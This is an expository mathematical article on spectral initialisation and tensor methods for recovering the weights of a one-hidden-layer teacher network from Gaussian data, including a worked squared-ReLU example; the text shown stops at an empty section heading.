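# Spectral initialisation and sample-complexity guarantees for recovering a teacher neural network

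## The problem of recovering a teacher network, and why the starting point matters

Spectral initialisation is a way of choosing the weights from which gradient descent starts. An algorithm builds a matrix from the training data, takes the matrix's leading eigenvectors as a first guess at the unknown weights, and then improves the guess by gradient descent. Some versions decompose a higher-order array instead of a matrix. Most of the theory concerns a setting in which a fixed neural network with unknown weights, the teacher, labels random inputs. A learner sees the inputs and labels and fits a second network of the same form, the student, to them. The learner succeeds if the student's weights agree with the teacher's. The questions are how many labelled examples this requires and whether an algorithm can find the weights in reasonable time.

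### The model and the loss

The usual teacher has one hidden layer. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, draw each input $x$ from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, so that its coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and give it the label

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x).$$

Each of the $k$ hidden neurons takes the inner product of the input with its own weight vector $w_i$ and applies the activation $\phi$, for example the ReLU, $\max\{z,0\}$. The output weights $v_i$ then combine the results. Given $n$ examples $(x_j, y_j)$, the learner looks for student vectors $\hat w_i$ that make the squared loss small:

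$$L(\hat W) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\phi(\hat w_i\cdot x_j) - y_j\Big)^2.$$

This form treats the output weights as known, though Zhong and colleagues recover them in a separate step. In the basic version, the labels have no noise, the learner knows $\phi$ and $k$, and $k$ is at most $d$.

The recovery guarantees depend heavily on the assumption that the inputs are Gaussian. On arbitrary data, training a one-hidden-layer network is NP-complete, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm that always succeeds. Gaussian inputs have the same distribution in every direction, so any direction that stands out after weighting the data by the labels must come from the teacher.

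The weight vectors, side by side, form a $d\times k$ matrix $W$, and the space they span is the signal subspace. The singular values of $W$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest is the condition number $\kappa$, which equals 1 for orthogonal vectors of equal length and grows without limit as two of the vectors approach the same direction. For two unit vectors 10 degrees apart, $\kappa\approx 11$.

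An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The spectral norm of such a matrix is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. This norm suits sampling error because the space of leading eigenvectors barely moves when the spectral norm of the error matrix is small compared with the gap between the leading eigenvalues and the rest. The matrix $ww^\top$ has rank one, and $w$ is, up to scaling, its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue. A tensor is like a matrix but with three or more indices. The rank-one tensor $w\otimes w\otimes w$ has entries $w_a w_b w_c$, and the tensors in this theory are sums of such terms, one per neuron. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient of the loss from the current weights.

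### Which weights the labels determine

Even unlimited data would not determine the weights completely, because different weights can produce identical labels. The $k$ neurons can be put in any of $k!$ orders without changing the network's output. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) notes that this symmetry holds for every activation, while other symmetries depend on the activation. Flipping the sign of $w_i$ leaves the output unchanged if $\phi$ is even, and flipping the signs of both $w_i$ and $v_i$ does so if $\phi$ is odd, as tanh is.

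The scale of a unit's weights is ambiguous when its activation is homogeneous, meaning that $\phi(cz)=c^p\phi(z)$ for every positive $c$. For example, doubling the weight vector that feeds a ReLU and halving its output weight leaves the function unchanged. Zhong and colleagues remove this ambiguity by absorbing the magnitude of each output weight $v_i$ into the input weight vector $w_i$, so that every output weight becomes $+1$ or $-1$.

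These ambiguities do little harm, because a convention fixes the scale and the error measure can allow for permutations and signs. In their simulations, Zhong and colleagues count a run as successful if some reordering of the student's neurons puts each weight vector within 1% of its teacher counterpart, with all output signs correct.

Squared neurons are a harder case. With $\phi(z)=z^2$ and all output weights equal to 1, the label is

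$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(w_i\cdot x)^2 = x^\top W W^\top x,$$

which depends on $W$ only through $WW^\top$. Multiplying $W$ on the right by any $k\times k$ orthogonal matrix $Q$ leaves that product alone, since $WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$. For two neurons, the pair $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$ labels every input exactly as $w_1$ and $w_2$ do. The equivalent teachers now form a continuum, with $k(k-1)/2$ free angles (ten of them for five neurons), and no convention about order or sign will pick out the right one. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, accordingly give up on the individual vectors and aim for the matrix $\sum_i w_iw_i^\top$, up to a scale factor. The signal subspace is still recoverable, because it is the span of that matrix.

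The same ambiguity is why tensors are used. A sum of terms $w_iw_i^\top$ does not determine the vectors $w_i$ unless they are orthogonal, whereas a sum of terms $w_i\otimes w_i\otimes w_i$ with linearly independent $w_i$ determines them up to order. *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* (Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar, 2015) uses third-order tensors for this reason, since weight vectors are seldom orthogonal in practice.

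### Three goals that are easy to confuse

"Learning the teacher" can mean at least three different achievements, and a sample count for one of them may have little bearing on another.

Weak recovery is the least demanding notion of recovery. For one neuron, the overlap is the inner product of the estimated and true directions, both of length 1, ignoring the sign if the activation makes it impossible to determine. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) defines weak recovery as an overlap that stays above some fixed positive number, with probability tending to 1, as the dimension grows. For several neurons, *Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models* (Defilippis, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to the subspace spanned by the true directions, requiring the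 estimate to keep a non-vanishing overlap with every direction in it. For one neuron, an overlap of 0.3 qualifies, even though the estimated direction is then about 73 degrees from the true one.

Near-exact recovery of the weights requires an overlap that approaches 1. Many papers call this strong recovery. For instance, Dai and Bruna (2026) require an overlap of at least $1-\varepsilon$ in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*. For vectors of length 1, the 1% criterion of Zhong and colleagues corresponds to an overlap of 0.99995.

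Accurate prediction requires only that the student's output be close to the teacher's. Near-exact recovery guarantees this, because a small change in the weights changes a ReLU's output only a little, but accurate prediction does not guarantee near-exact recovery. For example, if a teacher has two ReLU neurons with unit-length weight vectors 10 degrees apart, a student can have both its weight vectors along the bisector with length $\cos 5°$. The two functions then agree except on the thin wedge of inputs where one teacher neuron is active and the other is not. The root-mean-square prediction error is about 1.2% of the size of the teacher's output, but each weight vector is off by 8.7%, and the teacher's two separate directions cannot be identified from the student's weights.

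Recent algorithms exploit that gap. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that predicts the output of any teacher made of ReLUs with positive output weights. The number of examples and the running time are polynomial in $d$, $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$, however close together the neurons lie. The algorithm returns a linear function plus up to $2k$ ReLUs, and one direction may represent several teacher neurons. The algorithm in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) also needs no separation between neurons, and it returns a network of up to $k+\min\{k,d\}$ ReLUs. Neither algorithm is guaranteed to identify the teacher's individual weights, which seems to require some condition on $\kappa$ or on the separation of the neurons.

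### Why the loss is not convex

The loss is not convex, so gradient descent with small enough steps is not guaranteed to reach the minimum from every starting point, as it would be for a convex loss. The permutation symmetry shows why convexity fails. Suppose two teacher neurons with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ have the same output weight. The loss is zero at the true weights and remains zero if those two neurons are swapped. Halfway between these two solutions, both student neurons equal $(w_1+w_2)/2$ and the student gets labels wrong. The loss is therefore positive there, which is impossible for a convex function that is zero at both ends.

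The loss can also have local minima that, unlike the equivalent valleys, do not recover the teacher. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied what seems to be the easiest case, with orthogonal teacher vectors of length 1, output weights all equal to 1, Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. They ran gradient descent until it stalled at a point with clearly positive loss, then verified by computer, without rounding error, that the gradient there was tiny and the curvature was positive in every direction. A Taylor expansion then proves that a local minimum lies nearby. They found such minima for every number of neurons $k$ from 6 to 20, but none for fewer than six. The minima persist when the input dimension grows.

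Output weights of mixed sign can already create non-global minima with two neurons. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) analysed the loss landscape for two ReLU neurons without biases, assuming infinite data and output weights that are always optimal. All minima are global when the output weights have the same sign, but when the signs are opposite, there are local minima in which both student neurons align with the same teacher neuron, leaving the other unmatched. Moving a single student neuron slightly out of this arrangement increases the loss, so gradient descent remains there.

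### Basins, and how far off a random start is

Gradient descent converges to the true weights if it starts in their basin, the region around them where the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature in every direction is above some $m>0$. If the curvature also stays below $M$, each step of size $1/M$ multiplies the squared distance to the true weights by at most about $1-m/M$, so the error shrinks exponentially. Every permuted copy of the teacher has its own basin. Zhong and colleagues prove that basins exist for the ReLU, the squared ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh, given enough examples. Linear and squared activations don't meet their conditions. Squared activations fail because the loss is constant along the rotation described above, so its curvature in that direction is zero.

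The radius in their theorem shrinks as $k$ grows and as conditioning worsens, but it does not depend on $d$. A random guess, however, gets worse as $d$ grows. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1 and all have the same average, so its squared overlap with any fixed direction averages exactly $1/d$. The typical overlap is therefore about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000.

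A random unit vector whose overlap with the truth is 0.01 lies at an angle of 89.4 degrees to it and a distance of about 1.41 from it, farther than the all-zero vector, which is 1 away. Redrawing does not help much, because in 10,000 dimensions the chance that a random direction reaches an overlap of even 0.1 is below one in $10^{22}$. Ben Arous and colleagues note that the probability of weak recovery by guessing is exponentially small in the dimension. Having several neurons in the teacher does not help much either. With $k$ neurons in $d$ dimensions, the part of a random unit vector that lies in the signal subspace has length about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.022 for five neurons in 10,000 dimensions.

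Gradient descent can still succeed from outside the basin, because the loss may still slope toward the teacher. But when the overlap is near zero, that slope can be very small. Ben Arous and colleagues describe random starts as concentrated around an uninformative critical point of the average loss. They divide the run into a "search" phase, which ends with weak recovery, and a fast "descent" phase after it. Whether random starts are good enough depends on the activation and the teacher, as a later section discusses.

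The two-stage plan computes a starting point in the basin rather than searching for one. The learner forms a spectral estimate from label-weighted averages of the data, then runs gradient descent from it. For a single neuron, Chen and Shen (2025) note in *Learning single index model with gradient descent* that gradient descent from a spectral start typically reaches the well-behaved region in a number of steps that does not grow with the sample size $n$, compared with order $\log n$ steps from a random start. The saving can therefore be modest for one neuron. The case for the plan is stronger with many neurons, where bad local minima are a proven obstacle.

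### Where the method came from

Janzamin and colleagues supplied the first stage in 2015. Their algorithm averages the label times a third-order tensor function of the input, decomposes the result into rank-one terms, and recovers the hidden weights from those terms. For Gaussian inputs, the number of examples in their guarantee grows as $k\,d^3/\varepsilon^2$, multiplied by a factor that depends on the singular values of $W$. At $d=10{,}000$ the cubic term alone is $10^{12}$, and halving the target error quadruples the number of examples. Zhong and colleagues reduced this number in 2017. They first use a matrix to locate the signal subspace, so the tensor they decompose has side $k$ instead of $d$. They also need the initial estimate only to be accurate enough to land in the basin, because gradient descent provides the remaining accuracy. For smooth homogeneous activations such as the squared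 ReLU, the total becomes $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ times a polynomial in $k$, $\log d$ and the conditioning of $W$. They did not work out the degree of that polynomial. Their simulations, with five neurons, $\kappa=2$ and $d$ between 10 and 100, support the linear dependence on $d$, since the smallest $n$ at which all ten trials succeeded rose roughly in proportion to $d$.

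## Reading the weights from moments of the labelled data

A spectral estimate must use averages that the learner can compute from the examples and from which linear algebra can recover the weights. The simplest candidate is the average of the label times the input, $\mathbb{E}[y\,x]$. If the teacher has one neuron, we can choose coordinates in which its weight vector lies along the first axis, so the label depends only on $x_1$. Every other coordinate of $x$ is independent of the label and has mean zero, so its entry in the average is zero, and the average points along the weight vector. For a single ReLU neuron, this is enough to recover the direction of the weight vector.

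With $k$ neurons, $\mathbb{E}[y\,x]$ is a weighted sum of $k$ unknown directions, and the sum alone does not determine the individual directions. Recovering them requires averages involving higher powers of the input. For Gaussian inputs, these averages have a simple form when written with Hermite polynomials.

### The moment formula

There is one Hermite polynomial of each degree. The first five are

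$$He_0=1,\quad He_1=z,\quad He_2=z^2-1,\quad He_3=z^3-3z,\quad He_4=z^4-6z^2+3.$$

All of them come from one generating function, $\exp(tz-t^2/2)=\sum_j He_j(z)\,t^j/j!$. What makes them useful is how they behave on two correlated Gaussian variables. Take two unit vectors $p$ and $q$ with inner product $\rho$. The sum $s\,p\cdot x+t\,q\cdot x$ is Gaussian with variance $s^2+t^2+2\rho st$, and the mean of the exponential of a centred Gaussian is the exponential of half its variance. So

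$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s\,p\cdot x-s^2/2}\;e^{t\,q\cdot x-t^2/2}\big]=e^{\rho st}.$$

The right-hand side contains only matching powers of $s$ and $t$, so comparing coefficients gives $\mathbb{E}[He_i(p\cdot x)He_j(q\cdot x)]=0$ for $i\neq j$, and $j!\,\rho^j$ for $i=j$. Ge, Lee and Ma (2017) build their analysis in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design* on this identity.

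Now take one neuron with weight vector $w$, and write $\bar w=w/\|w\|$ for its direction. Its output is a function of the standard Gaussian variable $z=\bar w\cdot x$, and that function has a Hermite expansion:

$$\phi(\|w\|z)=\sum_j \frac{m_j}{j!}He_j(z),\qquad m_j=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\|w\|z)\,He_j(z)\big].$$

If the learner multiplies the label by $He_j(q\cdot x)$ for some unit vector $q$ and averages the product, only the order-$j$ term of the expansion remains, and it equals $m_j(\bar w\cdot q)^j$.

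The Hermite tensor $H_j(x)$ covers every direction $q$ at once, because inserting $q$ into each of its $j$ slots gives $He_j(q\cdot x)$. The tensor is $x$ for order 1 and the matrix $xx^\top-I$ for order 2. For order 3 it has entries $x_ax_bx_c-x_a\delta_{bc}-x_b\delta_{ac}-x_c\delta_{ab}$, where $\delta_{ab}$ is 1 if $a=b$ and 0 otherwise. For order 4 each entry is $x_ax_bx_cx_d$ minus the six terms of the form $x_ax_b\delta_{cd}$, plus the three products of the form $\delta_{ab}\delta_{cd}$.

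The values $T(q,\dots,q)$ determine a symmetric tensor $T$, so the Hermite moment of one neuron must be $m_j\,\bar w^{\otimes j}$, where $\bar w^{\otimes j}$ is the rank-one tensor made of $j$ copies of $\bar w$. Averages add, so for $k$ neurons

$$M_j=\mathbb{E}[y\,H_j(x)]=\sum_{i=1}^k v_i\,m_{j,i}\,\bar w_i^{\otimes j}.$$

The coefficient $m_{j,i}$ depends on the activation and on the length of $w_i$, but not on its direction. Zhong and colleagues state this formula for orders 1 to 4. Their printed definition of the fourth moment, taken literally, counts each of the three products $\delta_{ab}\delta_{cd}$ twice, which would add a full-rank term and ruin the decomposition. Implementations need the correct version, which their proofs use.

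Ge and colleagues connect these moments to the ordinary squared loss. If all weight vectors have length 1, the expected squared error of a student with weights $\hat w_i$ and output weights $\hat v_i$ is

$$\sum_{j}\frac{m_j^2}{j!}\,\Big\|\sum_i v_i w_i^{\otimes j}-\sum_i\hat v_i\hat w_i^{\otimes j}\Big\|^2,$$

with the norm taken entry by entry. Gradient descent on the squared loss is therefore already trying to match the moments of every order at once, by local search. The spectral method picks out a few low orders for which linear algebra can do the matching directly.

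### Which moments each activation leaves

Some of the coefficients are zero, and which ones are zero decides what the learner can use. Odd-order Hermite polynomials are odd functions and even-order ones are even, so it helps to split the activation into its odd and even parts. The ReLU is $z/2+|z|/2$. Its odd part is linear and contributes only at order 1, so $m_3$, $m_5$ and all later odd coefficients vanish. For the even orders, with $\|w\|=1$, the averages of $\max\{z,0\}$ times $1$, $z^2$ and $z^4$ are 0.399, 0.798 and 3.192. Then

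$$m_2=0.798-0.399=0.399,\qquad m_4=3.192-6(0.798)+3(0.399)=-0.399.$$

The squared ReLU is $z^2/2+z|z|/2$. Since $z^2=He_2+1$, the even part $z^2/2$ contributes only at orders 0 and 2, so $m_4=0$. The odd part $z|z|/2$ makes $m_3$ non-zero.

Integration by parts gives a quick check on $m_j$, which for a unit-length weight vector is the average of the $j$-th derivative of $\phi$. The second derivative of the squared ReLU is 2 on the positive half-line and 0 elsewhere, so $m_2 = 1$. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, use the same fact to explain why the method works. The third derivative of a one-hidden-layer network is a sum of terms $w_i\otimes w_i\otimes w_i$, and the Hermite moment equals the average of that derivative, so the learner gets derivative information even though it cannot differentiate the teacher. For other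 input distributions, the score function of the distribution replaces the Hermite tensor.

The coefficients for a weight vector of length 1 are:

| Activation | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | $m_3$ | $m_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.500 | 0.399 | 0 | −0.399 |
| Squared ReLU | 0.798 | 1 | 0.798 | 0 |
| erf, as $\int_0^z e^{-t^2}dt$ | 0.577 | 0 | −0.385 | 0 |
| $z^2$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Tanh and erf are odd functions, and the sigmoid is an odd function plus the constant $1/2$, which affects only the $He_0$ coefficient. All three activations therefore have $m_2=m_4=0$ for any length of the weight vector, and a method that used only $M_2$ would recover only sampling noise. Their third coefficient, $\|w\|\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(\|w\|z)(z^2-1)]$, is always negative because the slope $\phi'$ is largest where $z^2$ is small.

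For squared neurons (last row), the only informative moment is a matrix. There is no third- or fourth-order tensor from which to read individual weights, so the weights can be recovered only up to a rotation.

Biases change which coefficients vanish. For a ReLU neuron $\max\{\bar w\cdot x+b,0\}$, the coefficients of orders 2, 3 and 4 are the standard normal density at $b$ times $1$, $-b$ and $b^2-1$. The third moment is therefore generally non-zero, and the fourth vanishes if $b=\pm1$. But from order 2 on, two consecutive coefficients never both vanish, because consecutive Hermite polynomials share no root. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (2021) handles biases by using several consecutive orders. Its algorithm finds each direction up to sign from a tensor, then solves linear systems for the output weights and biases.

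### Why the second moment gives only the subspace

For the ReLU and the squared ReLU, the matrix $M_2=\sum_i v_i m_{2,i}\,\bar w_i\bar w_i^\top$ is available. If the weight vectors are linearly independent and no coefficient $v_i m_{2,i}$ is zero, $M_2$ has rank $k$ and its eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues span the signal subspace. Subtracting the identity in $xx^\top-I$ only shifts the eigenvalues so that the uninformative ones are zero.

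The individual eigenvectors of $M_2$ need not be the weight directions. For two orthogonal neurons of equal length with output weights $+1$, $M_2$ is a multiple of the projector onto their plane, which is the same for every orthonormal pair in that plane, so the rotation ambiguity of squared neurons recurs. If the neurons are not orthogonal, the eigenvectors cannot all be the weight directions, because a symmetric matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors. The eigenvectors are the weight directions when the neurons are orthogonal and have distinct coefficients, but the learner cannot determine from $M_2$ alone whether this condition holds.

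Higher orders distinguish the same two orthogonal neurons from other directions in their plane. Let $q$ be a unit vector in that plane at angle $\theta$ to $\bar w_1$. Inserting $q$ into every slot of the sum of rank-one terms gives $\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta=1$ at order 2, whatever the direction. At order 3 it gives $\cos^3\theta+\sin^3\theta$, which is 1 at either neuron and 0.71 midway between them. At order 4 the midway value drops to 0.5.

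When the neurons are not orthogonal, the peaks may not lie exactly at the weight vectors, but the decomposition is still unique. Borsoi and colleagues cite Kruskal's condition for uniqueness, which in its simplest form requires the vectors in two of the three tensor slots to be linearly independent and no two vectors in the remaining slot to be parallel. Linearly independent weight vectors satisfy this condition.

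The decomposition into rank-one terms, called the canonical polyadic decomposition, has this uniqueness, but other tensor factorisations do not. A higher-order singular value decomposition, for example, returns orthonormal vectors and a small core tensor, and *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) notes that those vectors are unique only up to rotation, just as for a matrix. Finding a canonical polyadic decomposition is NP-hard in general, but it is tractable when the number of terms does not exceed the dimension and the vectors are linearly independent.

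### Choosing the moments, and the probe vector

The algorithm of Zhong and colleagues needs one matrix, for the subspace, and one third-order tensor, for the individual directions. If a moment of the right order vanishes, the algorithm takes a higher one and fills the extra slots with a randomly chosen probe vector $u$. The matrix $P_2$ is the first non-zero entry in the list

$$M_2,\quad M_3(\cdot,\cdot,u),\quad M_4(\cdot,\cdot,u,u),$$

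and the tensor $P_3$ is the first non-zero entry in the list $M_3,\ M_4(\cdot,\cdot,\cdot,u)$. For the squared ReLU these are simply $M_2$ and $M_3$. The ReLU uses $M_2$ for the subspace but has no third moment, so its tensor is

$$M_4(\cdot,\cdot,\cdot,u)=\sum_i v_i\,m_{4,i}\,(u\cdot\bar w_i)\,\bar w_i^{\otimes 3}.$$

Sigmoid and tanh have a third moment but no second, so they need the probe vector for the matrix instead.

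Inserting the probe vector $u$ lowers the order of the tensor, keeps the directions, and multiplies each neuron's coefficient by $u\cdot\bar w_i$. A neuron orthogonal to $u$ would disappear from the sum, but for a random $u$ this has probability zero. Zhong and colleagues treat the inner products as constants, which is optimistic in high dimension. In 10,000 dimensions the typical inner product is 0.01, so the signal is a hundred times weaker than with a well-aligned $u$. For the ReLU, the learner can easily reduce this loss by finding the signal subspace from $M_2$, which requires no probe vector, and then drawing $u$ inside it. With two neurons, this raises the typical inner product to about 0.7. For sigmoid and tanh, the learner needs $u$ to find the subspace, so this remedy does not help with that first step.

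The probe vector $u$ also affects the signs of the eigenvalues of $M_3(\cdot,\cdot,u)$. Even if every output weight is positive, $u\cdot\bar w_i$ is typically positive for some neurons and negative for others, so the matrix has eigenvalues of both signs.

### Finding the subspace

The rest of the procedure is easiest to follow on an example. Take a squared-ReLU teacher with

$$w_1=(2,0,0,\dots,0),\quad v_1=+1,\qquad w_2=(0.6,0.8,0,\dots,0),\quad v_2=-1.$$

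The first vector has length 2, the second has length 1, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. The input dimension $d$ is at least 2. The calculation uses exact moments, as if the learner had unlimited data. With finite data, the algorithm randomly splits the examples into three parts, one for the subspace, one for the tensor, and one for the lengths and signs, so that the errors of one stage are independent of the data used in the next.

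The squared ReLU is homogeneous of degree 2, so each coefficient is the unit-length one times the squared length of the weight vector. The second moment is therefore $4\,\bar w_1\bar w_1^\top-\bar w_2\bar w_2^\top$. Its upper-left block is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3.64&-0.48\\-0.48&-0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

and its other entries are zero. The eigenvalues are 3.69, −0.69 and $d-2$ zeros. The first eigenvector is 6.3 degrees away from $\bar w_1$, and the second is 30.5 degrees away from $\bar w_2$. Together they span the right plane, but taking them as estimates of the two neurons would be a serious mistake for the second one.

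The negative eigenvalue comes from the negative output weight. In general, $P_2$ has as many negative eigenvalues as there are neurons with negative coefficients. An algorithm that kept the $k$ largest eigenvalues by signed value would miss those neurons, because negative eigenvalues such as −0.69 rank below the zeros. Zhong and colleagues therefore run the power method on two shifted matrices, $C\,I+P_2$ and $C\,I-P_2$, with $C$ at least twice the spectral norm of $P_2$. The power method starts from a random $d\times k$ matrix, then repeatedly multiplies it by the shifted matrix and re-orthogonalises its columns. This turns the columns toward the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

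With $C=8$ in the example, $8I+P_2$ has eigenvalues 11.69 and 7.31, and $8I-P_2$ has eigenvalues 8.69 and 4.31. The remaining eigenvalues of both matrices are 8. The top eigenvector of $8I+P_2$ is therefore the eigenvector of $P_2$ with eigenvalue 3.69, and the top eigenvector of $8I-P_2$ is the one with eigenvalue −0.69. Each run returns $k=2$ vectors. The algorithm computes the eigenvalue of $P_2$ for each of the four vectors, keeps the two vectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, and orthogonalises them. The columns of the resulting $d\times k$ matrix $V$ are an orthonormal basis of the signal subspace.

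The iteration converges exponentially, but the shift slows it down. For the weaker direction here, the unwanted part is multiplied by $8/8.69\approx0.92$ at each iteration. Reducing it a hundredfold therefore takes about 55 iterations, and an initial estimate does not need much more precision than that.

The matrix $P_2$ never has to exist in memory. The power method needs only its product with the current $d\times k$ matrix, and for the second moment that product is

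$$\hat P_2V=\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)}y\,\big(x\,(x^\top V)-V\big).$$

Computing the short row $x^\top V$ and then multiplying by $x$ takes about $2kd$ multiplications per example, whereas building $xx^\top$ takes $d^2$. For $d=10{,}000$ and $k=5$, that is 100,000 multiplications instead of 100 million. A pass over the data takes order $knd$ operations, compared with $nd^2$ for forming the matrix.

### Compressing and decomposing the tensor

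Once $V$ is known, every weight vector has a short description, $a_i=V^\top\bar w_i$, with only $k$ coordinates. The algorithm inserts $V$ into each slot of the third-order tensor and obtains

$$R_3=P_3(V,V,V)=\sum_i v_i\,m_{3,i}\,a_i^{\otimes3},$$

a tensor of size $k\times k\times k$ (with the probe-vector factors where they apply). Here too the learner skips the large object. The projected input $V^\top x$ is itself a standard Gaussian vector in $k$ dimensions, so the algorithm can average $y\,H_3(V^\top x)$ directly. At $d=10{,}000$ and $k=5$, the full tensor would have $10^{12}$ entries and the compressed one has 125. Filling in the compressed tensor costs about $k^3$ operations per example on top of the $kd$ for the projection, which stays within the stated $O(knd)$ as long as $k^2$ is not larger than $d$.

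Later algorithms extend this saving to higher orders. Zheng uses the fact that a Hermite tensor is an average of rank-one tensors, $H_q(x)=\mathbb{E}_Z[(x+iZ)^{\otimes q}]$, where $Z$ is an independent standard Gaussian vector and $i$ is the imaginary unit. At order 2, the right-hand side is $xx^\top-\mathbb{E}[ZZ^\top]=xx^\top-I$, which is the second Hermite tensor. *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models* (2024) also adds simulated Gaussian vectors to the data, so that a chain of small computations can replace a high-order tensor.

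In the example, the first two coordinate axes span the plane. The algorithm would return the two eigenvectors as its basis, but any orthonormal basis of the plane gives the same final answer, so the example uses the axes to keep the numbers simple. Then $a_1=(1,0)$ and $a_2=(0.6,0.8)$, and dividing the compressed tensor by the known constant 0.798 gives $4a_1^{\otimes3}-a_2^{\otimes3}$.

The learner sees only the eight entries of this tensor and has to find $a_1$ and $a_2$. Inserting a vector $\theta$ into one slot turns the tensor into a matrix $\sum_i\lambda_i a_ia_i^\top$, whose coefficients depend on $\theta$ but whose vectors do not. With $\theta=(1,1)$ and $\theta'=(1,-1)$ the two matrices are

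$$B=\begin{pmatrix}3.496&-0.672\\-0.672&-0.896\end{pmatrix},\qquad B'=\begin{pmatrix}4.072&0.096\\0.096&0.128\end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither has $a_1$ and $a_2$ as its eigenvectors. But if $A$ is the matrix with columns $a_1$ and $a_2$, then $B=ADA^\top$ and $B'=AD'A^\top$ with diagonal $D$ and $D'$, and so $B(B')^{-1}=A\,D(D')^{-1}A^{-1}$. The columns of $A$ are therefore the eigenvectors of

$$B(B')^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-6\\0&-7\end{pmatrix}.$$

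The eigenvector for eigenvalue 1 is $(1,0)$, and the one for −7 is proportional to $(0.6,0.8)$. These are the two neurons' directions, recovered even though they are not orthogonal. This two-matrix calculation is known as Jennrich's algorithm, and *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* uses it on Hermite moments.

When the moments are estimated, using only two matrices is fragile, because the result depends on how well separated the eigenvalues are. Zhong and colleagues instead use a method from Kuleshov, Chaganty and Liang (2015). *Tensor Factorization via Matrix Factorization* describes how to insert many random vectors $\theta$ and look for one change of basis that makes all the resulting matrices as nearly diagonal as possible, so that an unlucky $\theta$ has little effect on the result. Zhong and colleagues used 100 random vectors in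 their simulations. Kuleshov and colleagues also describe a second round that uses the first estimates to choose better vectors. In tests with ten factors, this round cut the number of matrices needed to reach the best attainable accuracy from 60 to 20 when the factors were orthogonal, but helped much less when they were not.

The accuracy bound that Zhong and colleagues borrow applies to the change of basis that globally minimises the total off-diagonal mass, which the solver may not find in practice. Kuleshov and colleagues report that their solver for non-orthogonal factors can stop at a local optimum, though in their experiments this seemed to happen only when some factors were nearly parallel. This matters because the overall method is meant to avoid bad local minima. Still, the problem looks more like an inconvenience than a flaw, because Jennrich's algorithm could be used instead.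 It is a direct calculation with no local optima, although it is more sensitive to noise.

### Recovering lengths and signs

The decomposition does not determine the lengths of the weight vectors, the signs of their directions or the signs of the output weights. Since $-(-a)^{\otimes3}=a^{\otimes3}$, a neuron with output weight $+1$ and direction $a$ gives the same third-order tensor as one with output weight $-1$ and direction $-a$. Suppose the decomposition in the example returns $\hat a_1=(1,0)$ and $\hat a_2=(-0.6,-0.8)$, the second with the wrong sign. Let $s_i$ be the sign that corrects $\hat a_i$, so $s_1=+1$ and $s_2=-1$.

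Zhong and colleagues settle everything with two linear systems, one from an odd moment and one from an even moment. For the squared ReLU these are $M_1$ and $M_2$:

$$\sum_i z_i\,V\hat a_i=M_1,\qquad \sum_i r_i\,\hat a_i\hat a_i^\top=V^\top M_2V.$$

The unknowns are $z_i$ and $r_i$. Flipping $\hat a_i$ changes the sign of $z_i$ but not $r_i$, so $r_i$ has the sign of the output weight, and the sign of $z_i$ is the product of that sign and the sign of $\hat a_i$. Recovering both signs therefore requires one odd moment and one even moment.

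In the example, $M_1=0.798\,(4\bar w_1-\bar w_2)$, whose first two coordinates are $(2.713,-0.638)$. Its second coordinate gives $-0.8\,z_2=-0.638$, so $z_2=0.798$. The first gives $z_1=2.713+0.6(0.798)=3.192$. For a homogeneous activation of degree $p$, $|z_i|$ equals the unit-length coefficient times $\|w_i\|^p$. Here $p=2$, so the lengths are

$$\|w_1\|=\sqrt{3.192/0.798}=2,\qquad \|w_2\|=\sqrt{0.798/0.798}=1.$$

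The second system has right-hand side $\begin{pmatrix}3.64&-0.48\\-0.48&-0.64\end{pmatrix}$. The off-diagonal entry gives $0.48\,r_2=-0.48$, so $r_2=-1$ and $r_1=3.64+0.36=4$. The output weights are therefore $+1$ and $-1$. For the second neuron, $z_2$ is positive but the output weight is negative, so $\hat a_2$ has the wrong sign. Flipping it and multiplying by the length gives $(0.6,0.8)$. All parameters of the teacher are now correct.

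Finite data gives the directions and lengths only approximately, but the signs are discrete, so they are exactly right when the error is small enough. If the activation is even or odd, the moments of the opposite parity vanish, and no amount of data could resolve the sign ambiguity that remains. The total running time, including this step, is $O(knd)$ up to logarithmic factors.

### Why the last step needs a homogeneous activation

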